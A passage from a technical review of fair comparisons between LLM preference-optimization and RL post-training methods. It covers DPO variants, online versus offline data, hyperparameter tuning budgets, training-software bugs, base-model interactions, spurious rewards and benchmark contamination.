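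Researchers disagree about which part of a pair matters most. Ivison and colleagues concluded that choosing the right answer as the preferred one matters more than how good the answers are. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. Improving those answers consistently helped, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. They also derived the model that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently:

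$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. If β is 1 and the starting model wrote the rejected answers, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and only $\pi_w$ remains. Ideal training would then produce a model that writes like the source of the preferred answers, so a better source would give a better model. The two findings may be compatible, since a better labeller also picks better preferred answers from the same pool.

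### When the best method depends on the data

Varying one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with every combination of five methods and four preference sets built on the same 32,000 prompts. One of their new methods was APO-Zero, a pointwise method that Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested. DPO can lower the probability of both answers as long as the gap between them widens, whereas APO-Zero raises the preferred answer's probability.

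The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the pairs | SFT | DPO | APO-Zero | APO-Zero minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, from UltraFeedback | −1.95 | 1.10 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Two answers by the starting model, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 | 4.00 | 4.65 | 0.65 |
| The starting model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it | 0.95 | 0.55 | 7.65 | 7.10 |
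| The starting model's answer and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | 2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 | 3.30 |

APO-Zero would appear to be 7 points better than DPO with only the revised answers, and equal to it with only UltraFeedback. In the last row, plain SFT on the preferred answers beats both.

The 7.1-point lead is probably too high. Each score comes from whichever of 18 checkpoints did best on that same benchmark, and the lead was only 0.9 points on a later version with different questions. β was also 0.1 throughout, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best for DPO on another 8B model.

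Older data can also make a strong model worse, because training may make weaker models' answers more likely. About 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best method in the UltraFeedback row was APO-Down, which gained 2.70 points. It lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one more.

### Data that appear during training

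DPO normally works offline, using pairs that exist before training begins, whereas PPO and GRPO are online methods, which train the model on answers it writes during training. Two online methods therefore never use quite the same data, even with identical prompts. Ivison and colleagues used the same labelled pairs for DPO and PPO, but PPO also trained the model on its own answers. PPO's 0.7-point lead combines the effects of the algorithm and the extra data.

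Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated these effects by running DPO both ways. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same kind of user prompts and the same reward model. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under two judges:

| Training | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
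| None | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, training DPO online, on newly generated answers, raised its score by 29.9 points. That is nearly four times online DPO's 7.9-point lead over GRPO, which also trains online. GRPO beat offline DPO by 22.0 points, a gap that could be mistaken for the benefit of a better algorithm. It is less certain which online method is better, because GRPO scored higher than online DPO on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge.

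Training does not have to be fully online to get most of the benefit. When the researchers updated the model that wrote the answers once every ten training steps, DPO still reached 81.6. On MATH-500, offline DPO scored 53.7%, while all the online and partly online runs scored between 57.2% and 58.9%.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that either approach is always better. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), training through a reward model can do worse when the reward model is too limited to represent people's true preferences, while DPO can do worse when the language model is too limited.

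### Reward models built on a different model

Online comparisons also depend on whether the reward model suits the model being trained. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO from Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The table omits three reward models that were poor by design or otherwise, and two trained only on a different preference dataset.

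| Reward model built on | Number | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models with higher benchmark scores produced weaker language models. PPO appears to score 4 to 6 points lower than DPO with one of the Llama-based reward models, but roughly ties with it when using a Tulu-based one. The Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models all derive from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so sharing a base model is not enough to make a reward model suitable.

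The Llama-based reward models did better than the Tulu-based ones at picking the best of 16 answers that Tulu 3 8B SFT had already written, so they were not worse in general. The PPO gap also remained when the researchers changed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They did not establish its cause, although they found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on. They tested only three Llama-based reward models and one starting model, so the size of the effect in other setups is uncertain.

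*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also found that the most effective reward model depended on the starting model, and was not always the most accurate one. The choice of reward model can also greatly affect the final result. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a Llama 3.1 model trained with the paper's new reward model improved by 9.0% on average, and outperformed the same model trained with a rival reward model by 6.7%.

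### A frozen set or a shared procedure

Researchers can control the data either by giving every model the same fixed set of pairs or by applying the same procedure for making pairs to each starting model.

| Control | Same for every model | What still differs between starting models |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen set | Prompts, answers, labels | How good the answers are compared with what the model already writes |
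| Shared procedure | Prompts, number of answers, labelling model | The answers themselves, and how well the labelling model suits them |

Fixed datasets are easy to publish and check, and they remain common. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses UltraFeedback for both the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. *Less Data, Better Alignment* trains its main pairwise baselines on 10,000 pairs each and KTO on 20,000 single answers. It also tests different data filters separately from the training methods, which helps show whether a gain comes from data selection.

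When offline methods start from the same checkpoint, using a fixed dataset entirely removes the difference in data. A fixed dataset does not do this across several checkpoints, because the same answer may be better than what a weak model would write but worse than what a strong model would. If one method handles poor answers better than another, its advantage will seem to depend on the base model when it actually depends on the match between model and data.

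With a shared procedure, each model learns from answers close to its own level. *DCRM* (2025) found that pairs written by the starting model contained more of the desired differences between good and bad answers than pairs from fixed outside sources. But a stronger model also writes better training answers, so a shared procedure doesn't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the data. Labels also matter. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a model that handles images as well as text, and found that using the model's own answers was not enough. The gains depended on scoring those answers in more detail.

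If a paper changes both the offline method and the data, four runs from one checkpoint, one for each combination of method and dataset, can separate their effects. An online method uses answers generated during training, so the answers cannot be held fixed, but the prompts, reward model and number of sampled answers can. Researchers should also run the older loss online, as Lanchantin and colleagues did with DPO. Without that run, the gain can be attributed only to the whole training procedure, including the fresh answers, not to the new loss alone.

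## Loss functions, tuning effort and software errors

A comparison can be unfair even when two methods start from the same checkpoint and train on the same preference pairs, because each loss function works best with its own settings. A new method may lead because researchers tuned the baseline badly or trained it with faulty software. Each problem has shifted scores by more than 5 points in measured cases.

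### Why equal settings are not equal treatment

Most DPO-type losses contain a coefficient β, but it multiplies different quantities in different losses. In DPO it multiplies a sum over the tokens in an answer, and in SimPO it multiplies an average per token. For an answer of 300 tokens, the sum is 300 times the average, so a β of 0.01 in DPO has roughly the effect of a β of 3 in a loss that averages. If both losses used the same β, at least one would be far from its useful range.

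A shared value can favour one method even when both use β on the same scale. The clearest example comes from *LSC-DPO*, which introduced a variant of DPO in October 2026. In ordinary DPO, each pair's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where the margin $m$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. If β is large, this factor shrinks towards zero after only a small change in the model, and the pair stops having much effect. LSC-DPO waits until the factor has fallen below a threshold and then adjusts β at every training step $k$:

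$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k \exp\big[-\eta\,(\beta_k m_k - z^*)\big]$$

Here $m_k$ is the average margin in the current batch, $z^*$ is a target for the product $\beta_k m_k$, and η sets the speed of adjustment. β falls when the product is above the target and rises when it is below. DPO keeps the β that researchers choose fixed throughout training, while LSC-DPO uses it only as a starting value.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B at five starting values. β-DPO and ε-DPO are earlier methods that also vary β during training.

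| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO | LSC-DPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 22.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 | 8.6 |

As β rises from 0.01 to 0.80, DPO's score falls from 19.2 to 6.6, about the same as the SFT checkpoint's score before preference training (6.8). LSC-DPO leads DPO by 3.5 points when both use 0.01 and by 10.4 when both use 0.10. A paper could report either lead and truthfully state that the two methods had identical settings. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, for example, used 0.10 throughout their comparison. The choice of β also changes the order of the older methods. β-DPO scores 2.6 points below DPO at 0.01 and 2.1 points above it at 0.10.

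LSC-DPO depends less on the starting value than DPO does, with a spread of 7.5 points compared with 12.6, which is useful to anyone who can do only a little tuning. Its best score is also 3.5 points higher than DPO's, but that lead may be overstated. The smallest β in the experiment was 0.01, and DPO was still improving as β fell, so a value nearer Gorbatovski and colleagues' 0.003 might have worked better for DPO.

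As a further control, the researchers ran DPO with β following a fixed schedule between the starting and final values that LSC-DPO had used. The best schedule scored 20.3, so changing β over time accounts for 1.1 points of the 3.5-point gain. The other 2.4 come from adjusting β in response to the margins.

### A fair tuning budget

A fair tuning budget gives every method the same number of trials and chooses the best trial on data kept apart from the test. A trial here means training a model once with one combination of settings. The result still depends on how many trials each method gets, so Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best score a researcher should expect after $n$ trials. If the settings are random draws, and $P(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that score $v$ or lower, this is

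$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big]$$

The best of $n$ trials is $v$ or lower only if all $n$ are, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all of them fall below $v$ gives the probability that the best is exactly $v$. Researchers can calculate the whole curve from tuning runs they have already done.

As a small example, treat the five starting values of β in the table above as five equally likely trials. With two trials, the chance of hitting DPO's best score of 19.2 at least once is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%. Weighting all five scores in this way gives:

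| Trials | DPO, expected best | LSC-DPO, expected best | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.64 | 18.38 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 12.82 | 19.92 | 7.10 |
| 3 | 14.29 | 20.76 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 16.18 | 21.61 | 5.43 |

The lead shrinks as the budget grows. These are test scores at hand-picked values, so they only illustrate the formula. In one of Dodge and colleagues' own cases, which involved classifying the sentiment of sentences, simple logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a neural network when each had fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network had higher expected accuracy with more.

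The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, so its estimate for five draws from five trials is lower than the best score in the table. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimator tends to be too low and derived an unbiased alternative. The original team, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), then compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. A low-variance estimate may matter more than an unbiased one for ranking methods.

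The second half of the definition, choosing on separate data, guards against rewarding luck. If a researcher tries eight equally good settings on the test itself, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.1 points, the highest score will overstate that setting's true performance by about 1.6 points on average.

This risk is hard to rule out even in careful work. The LSC-DPO paper reports that the method's control settings were chosen on a different dataset, which favored targets $z^*$ between 0.35 and 0.45. The headline results use 0.40 for Llama-3-8B and 0.35 for Qwen3-8B, which are also the best of the eight targets tried on AlpacaEval 2. The other targets tested in that range give leads over DPO of 1.7 and 1.9 points on Llama, compared with 3.5 at the headline target, and of 1.4 and 1.7 points on Qwen, compared with 4.9. Each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points,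 so the smaller leads could be noise.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Dodge and colleagues point out that methods differ in how many settings they have and how much compute each run takes. Researchers may also have narrowed the search range for a popular method over years of use, and that earlier work is hard to count in its tuning budget.

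A comparison in which one method had fewer tuning trials can still show that method is better, since giving it more trials would not overturn a win. If the method with more trials wins, the cause could be the method, the extra tuning or both. This problem arises whenever a paper tunes its own method more than the baselines and reports that its method won. Readers often can't tell which method had more trials. Among 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

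### What happens when every method gets tuned

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) is the historical model for this kind of study. It compared seven variants of the generative adversarial network, which learns to make images by competing with a second network trained to spot fakes. All but one used the same architecture. The researchers tried 100 random settings for each variant on each of four image collections, then retrained the best version 50 times with different random seeds.

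Most variants reached similar quality, and none consistently beat an early version of the method. A "bad" variant with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. The ranking also depended on the images. The variant that did best on celebrity faces did worst on handwritten digits. But the study met only half of the definition of a fair budget, because it picked the best settings by comparing generated images with the test images.

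Preference optimization shows a similar pattern. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, criticized the habit of comparing the best version of a new method from a wide hyperparameter search with a baseline at its default settings. They tuned DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO (a version of DPO that divides by answer length) on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. They then used a reward model to grade answers to prompts from a dataset not used in training.

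SimPO and DPO performed similarly at their best settings. SimPO's answers beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. Between the runs at the 75th percentile of each method, DPO won on only 44.3%. Many DPO runs had barely improved on the SFT model. Someone with a small tuning budget would probably do better with SimPO, even though the two would perform about equally well after a long search.

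How robust a method looks also depends on the range searched. Ahrabian and colleagues tried β from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a factor of 50, and from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, a factor of 2.5. They reasonably widened each range until scores levelled off or became erratic, but a narrower range for DPO would have contained fewer failures. They also tested 24 combinations of SimPO's two coefficients, compared with five values of DPO's one. The near-tie in best scores is more convincing because SimPO had more chances to score high. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours for just three methods and one model.

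Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms, by the abstract's count, with a small hyperparameter search for each. They did more than 3,500 training runs on Google's Gemma 2B. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three hyperparameters. All the algorithms shared two of these hyperparameters, the learning rate and the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The researchers chose the third for each algorithm after talking to its inventors.

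The table shows how often a 7B judge preferred some of the trained models to the SFT model, in percent:

| Algorithm | Summarizing Reddit posts | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler relative of PPO. Each figure is based on 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. The top three methods in dialogue are therefore tied, but IPO's drop from 69% in summarization to 51% in dialogue is too large to be explained by sampling noise alone. A paper that tested only summarization would rank IPO with the leaders.

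PPO's low ranking is harder to interpret. Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rates in the search, so even lower rates may work better. An equal search over three hyperparameters may also be enough for a simple method but too little for a complicated one. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on a single algorithm might produce better results than their broad survey.

### Adding one component at a time

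New losses often combine several changes, so even a well-tuned comparison does not show which change helped. Zhao and colleagues sorted the ideas in more than ten DPO variants into seven components and tested most of them one at a time. Their final method, RainbowPO, keeps three:

- Length normalization divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens.
- Reference mixing blends the usual reference model with the fixed margin from SimPO.
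- Contextual scaling strengthens or weakens the signal from each pair according to how uncertain the reference model is.

They also changed the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. The table shows, in points, how each change affected the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The scores have standard errors of about 0.8.

| Change | Added alone to DPO | Added in sequence | Lost when removed from the final method |
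|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +2.39 | 5.98 |
| Reference mixing | −1.70 | +3.18 | 1.14 |
| Warm-up | not tested | +1.07 | not tested |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +3.14 | 3.14 |

Adding the four changes in sequence raises DPO from 41.88 to 51.66, but the measured effect of each change depends on which others are already in place. Reference mixing appears harmful on its own, is the most helpful step in the sequence, and matters little once contextual scaling is present. A paper that reports only one of the three columns gives an incomplete account. Testing every combination of the three components would take eight runs, not counting tuning.

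Some of the 9.8-point rise comes from the warm-up rather than the new loss. The warm-up is part of the training schedule, and any method could use it. RainbowPO beats DPO's tuned score of 43.65 by 8.0 points. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 scores to tune at least one setting, for a component they later dropped. Contextual scaling added only 0.57 points when the judge was Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-4.

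Adding an SFT term, one of the rejected components, to length-normalized DPO lowered performance by 4.37 points, which is consistent with Gorbatovski and colleagues' results for ORPO.

### Baselines trained with faulty software

Even a well-chosen baseline can score too low if its training code contains an error. The best-measured case involves mixed-policy methods, which teach a model mathematics from example solutions and its own attempts at the same time. Their inventors reported that these methods beat the standard sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two errors in widely used training software.

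The larger error was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into limited memory. When a batch of training examples is too big to process at once, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) and then updates the model. DeepSpeed can save memory by moving the update step to the computer's main processor. In that mode, it copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the processor. With a batch split into eight equal micro-batches, the model would have learned from one eighth of the examples, without any error message. The fault entered the code in September 2024 and affected several programs built on DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory.

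The second error, in OpenRLHF, was that the program averaged the SFT loss within each small batch and then took the mean of those averages, instead of averaging over all answer tokens. Suppose one batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty calculation gives 1.5, because each token in the first batch counts nine times as much as one in the second.

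Limozin and colleagues trained the SFT baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each error repaired in turn, using three random seeds. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one of general knowledge:

| SFT baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Separate program, verl | 53.8 |

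Fixing the errors adds 5.7 points, nearly all of them from the DeepSpeed fix. The repaired version's results closely match those from verl, an independent training program, which is good evidence that the repaired version works correctly. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed error lowered only the baseline's score.

Poor settings lowered baseline scores almost as much as faulty code did. The paper that introduced SRFT, one of the mixed-policy methods, trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than its competitors used, a larger batch and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, the baseline scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 at the usual ones. Against the stronger baseline, SRFT's lead over SFT falls from 7.6 points to 2.1.

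With the baseline corrected, the standard sequence came out ahead in mathematics. The averages here cover six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

The 22.2-point lead on Llama is less certain than the 3.8-point lead on Qwen, because HPT's published score came from a simpler prompt format. However, two mixed-policy methods that Limozin and colleagues reran scored only 14.4 and 15.6 on Llama.

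The standard sequence also has an extra stage, so its lead might come from more training. To check this, the researchers cut its reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50 and raised the learning rate. It still scored 55.6 on Qwen, with about 55% of the computation used by LUFFY and 41% of that used by ReLIFT, both mixed-policy methods.

These results undermine the published comparisons, but do not show that mixing the two kinds of training is useless. Nobody had tried it on top of a properly trained SFT checkpoint, where it might still help. SRFT also kept a 2.6-point lead on three tests of science and general knowledge. For ReLIFT and HPT, Limozin and colleagues assumed that the baselines contained the same errors, because the original papers did not give enough detail to check.

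Retraining the baseline in an independent program would have exposed the problem, as would comparing gradient sizes, which were far too small in the faulty runs. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since accepted the fix, but it does not correct published scores. SFT baseline scores from September 2024 until the fix may be too low if training split batches and ran the update step on the CPU.

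## Repeating the comparison on other base models

A same-base comparison with fair tuning and working software shows which method worked best from one starting checkpoint. Another method may work better from a different checkpoint, and testing only one checkpoint cannot rule that out. In *Spurious Rewards*, for example, random rewards produced gains mainly on one family of models.

### The method-by-base interaction

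The method-by-base interaction is the amount by which the difference between two methods changes when the base model changes. For methods $m_1$ and $m_2$ and starting checkpoints $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is

$$I = [S(m_1,c_2) - S(m_2,c_2)] - [S(m_1,c_1) - S(m_2,c_1)]$$

If the interaction $I$ is zero, one method leads the other by the same amount from both starting models. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO's lead over DPO ranged from 3.8 to 6.4 points across four starting models. The largest interaction between any two of them was therefore 2.6 points, and the average lead of 5.0 points describes all four cases fairly well.

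Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found a much larger one. Li built OXRL, a single code base for 51 training algorithms, and used it for about 240 training runs. The main comparison covered eight algorithms and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, although the online algorithms ran only on the two smallest. All the models trained on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The table shows accuracy on its test problems, in percent:

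| Size | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SimPO minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 | −7.9 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 | −15.7 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 | −11.5 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 | +9.4 |

SimPO trails SFT by 15.7 points at 1.5B and leads it by 9.4 at 7B, so the interaction, which is the change in that gap between sizes, is 9.4 + 15.7 = 25.1 points. About half of it comes from DPO overtaking SFT (12.7 points) and the other half from SimPO overtaking DPO (12.4). Averaging the two sizes puts SimPO about 3 points behind SFT, which doesn't match the result at either size.

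Li draws three main conclusions:

- Rankings change with model size. An online method similar to GRPO did best at 1.5B, while SimPO went from last among the offline methods at 1.5B to first at 7B.
- Changing the loss hardly helps. Of 20 losses in the DPO family, counting DPO itself, none was significantly better than DPO at 1.5B, and SimPO was significantly worse.
- The choice of method matters mainly on the task used in training. The trained 1.5B models differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.5 on MATH and on the average of three general benchmarks.

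The results on other tasks are weak evidence for comparing the methods. Training on GSM8K left every model within 0.3 points of the untrained one on the general benchmarks, so those benchmarks could show little difference between methods. On MATH, a score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods, so their new order could easily be due to chance.

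### What else changed between 1.5B and 7B

Li attributes the reversal between SimPO and SFT to model size, but other parts of the comparison also affected it. The largest is the grading. Strict grading accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible grading looks for a number anywhere in the output. Li reports both for the original runs:

| Size | Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
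| 1.5B | SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| 1.5B | SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| 3B | Untrained | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible grading, SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7, and SimPO drops from first to fourth of the five offline methods. The interaction between 1.5B and 7B falls from 20.6 points in these runs to 13.2. At 3B, training with SFT raises the score by 7 points under strict grading but lowers it by 19 under flexible grading.

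Flexible grading can pick up the wrong number if a model keeps writing after its final answer, so it is not necessarily fairer. But a method that wins under only one of the two graders may have improved the model's formatting more than its mathematics. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal.

SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may also be due to its settings. Li says that the 20 losses ran with their published default settings, but SimPO had a β of 0.1. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5, and used 10 for one of their Llama-3 experiments. The target margin was 0.5, so the loss reaches its target only when

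$$0.1\,\Delta = 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta = 5$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. A difference of 5 makes each token of the preferred answer about 150 times as likely, on average, as each token of the rejected one. With Meng and colleagues' β of 10 and margin of 3, a difference of 0.3 is enough, or 1.35 times as likely. In Li's runs, pairs that the model already ordered correctly therefore kept pushing on it at almost full strength. The same settings did well at 7B under strict grading, so they do not explain everything, but a tuned SimPO might have trailed by much less at 1.5B.

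The training data for SFT and SimPO differed too. SFT trained on GSM8K's reference solutions, whereas the preference methods used pairs of the models' own answers. A 7B model that already solves 76% of the problems may have little to learn from the reference solutions. If so, part of the interaction comes from the data rather than the loss.

Finally, the 7B models were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while the smaller models in the main comparison had all their weights trained. To check whether this mattered, Li also ran three methods with LoRA at 3B. SFT and SimPO scored within 0.4 points of their full-training results, and DPO changed by 1.6 points, which is within its variation between seeds. With LoRA at both sizes, the interaction between 3B and 7B is still 20.5 points under strict grading. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation,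 although nobody ran full training at 7B, where LoRA's effect could differ.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately, so their results are better evidence that the gap between methods depends on model size. ORPO led ASFT by only 0.1 points on their 3B Llama model and by 7.5 on the 8B one, an interaction of 7.4 points.

### Why "no significant winner" does not mean equal

For the comparison of 20 losses, Li trained each one five times. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. If another loss varies as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

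$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5} + \frac{2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

Li also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test because running 19 tests raises the chance of a false positive. With five runs per loss, a variant would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass. Li says five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point improvement, but that cannot be right when the standard error is 1.4.

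The best variant, ORPO, led DPO by 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 before the correction. DPOP, which also modifies DPO, led by 3.9. Both could be real improvements, but the results suggest that most of these variants are not dramatically better than DPO at this size and with these settings. To show that they are equal, Li would have had to decide how small a difference counts as negligible and then run enough seeds to exclude anything larger. The paper's estimate that the loss has an effect of about 1 point is also open to doubt, because at 7B, the largest size, the four preference losses differ by up to 5.6 points under strict grading and 4.0 under flexible grading.

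Li found a fault in the seeding after the main experiments. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples, uses its own seed, 0 by default, and OXRL did not pass it the seed chosen for each run. Most supposedly independent runs of the offline methods therefore trained on the same examples in the same order and ended with identical weights. For example, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds at 1.5B.

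Li corrected the error and retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the order of the methods stayed the same. Li reports no corrected runs at 7B, so the spread of 0.0 given there reflects the error rather than real stability. In the 20-loss comparison, Li reports that 12 of the losses ended training with identical loss values for all five seeds, yet all 20 show some spread in accuracy. The paper does not explain this spread, which makes both the comparison and the standard error above less certain.

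### Random rewards that help one model family

All of Li's models belong to one family. *Spurious Rewards* shows how misleading results from a single family can be. Its experiments all used GRPO and the same training problems, and varied only the reward rule. One rule rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded each answer with probability 0.5, regardless of its content. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by about 16 points after 150 training steps, from 49.4% to 65.0%, and by 21.4 points after 300 steps. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

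Chandak and colleagues' objection to the low starting score applies to these gains, but a low baseline does not explain why the other families responded so differently. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. The team that tested random rewards also tried two published methods that use very few labels or none. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single labelled problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on other families, so the methods' original results, obtained mostly on Qwen, did not support a general claim.

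The random-reward run works like a placebo. Its 21.4-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B cannot come from information about which answers are correct, because the rewards were random. Only the remaining 7.7 points can be credited to that information. A paper that credited its reward with the full 29.1 points would overstate the benefit almost fourfold.

*Spurious Rewards* traces much of the gain to a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned in pretraining. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote Python code in its reasoning, which it could not run. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python, without any training, raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

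### Memorized test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining (contamination) and that random rewards helped it recall the answers. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, it completed none of the problems exactly.

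Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have memorized. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps to work out, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of them. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step expressions. The answers often have many decimal places, so the reward depended on how close the model came, with absolute and relative error weighted equally.

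Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it scored higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

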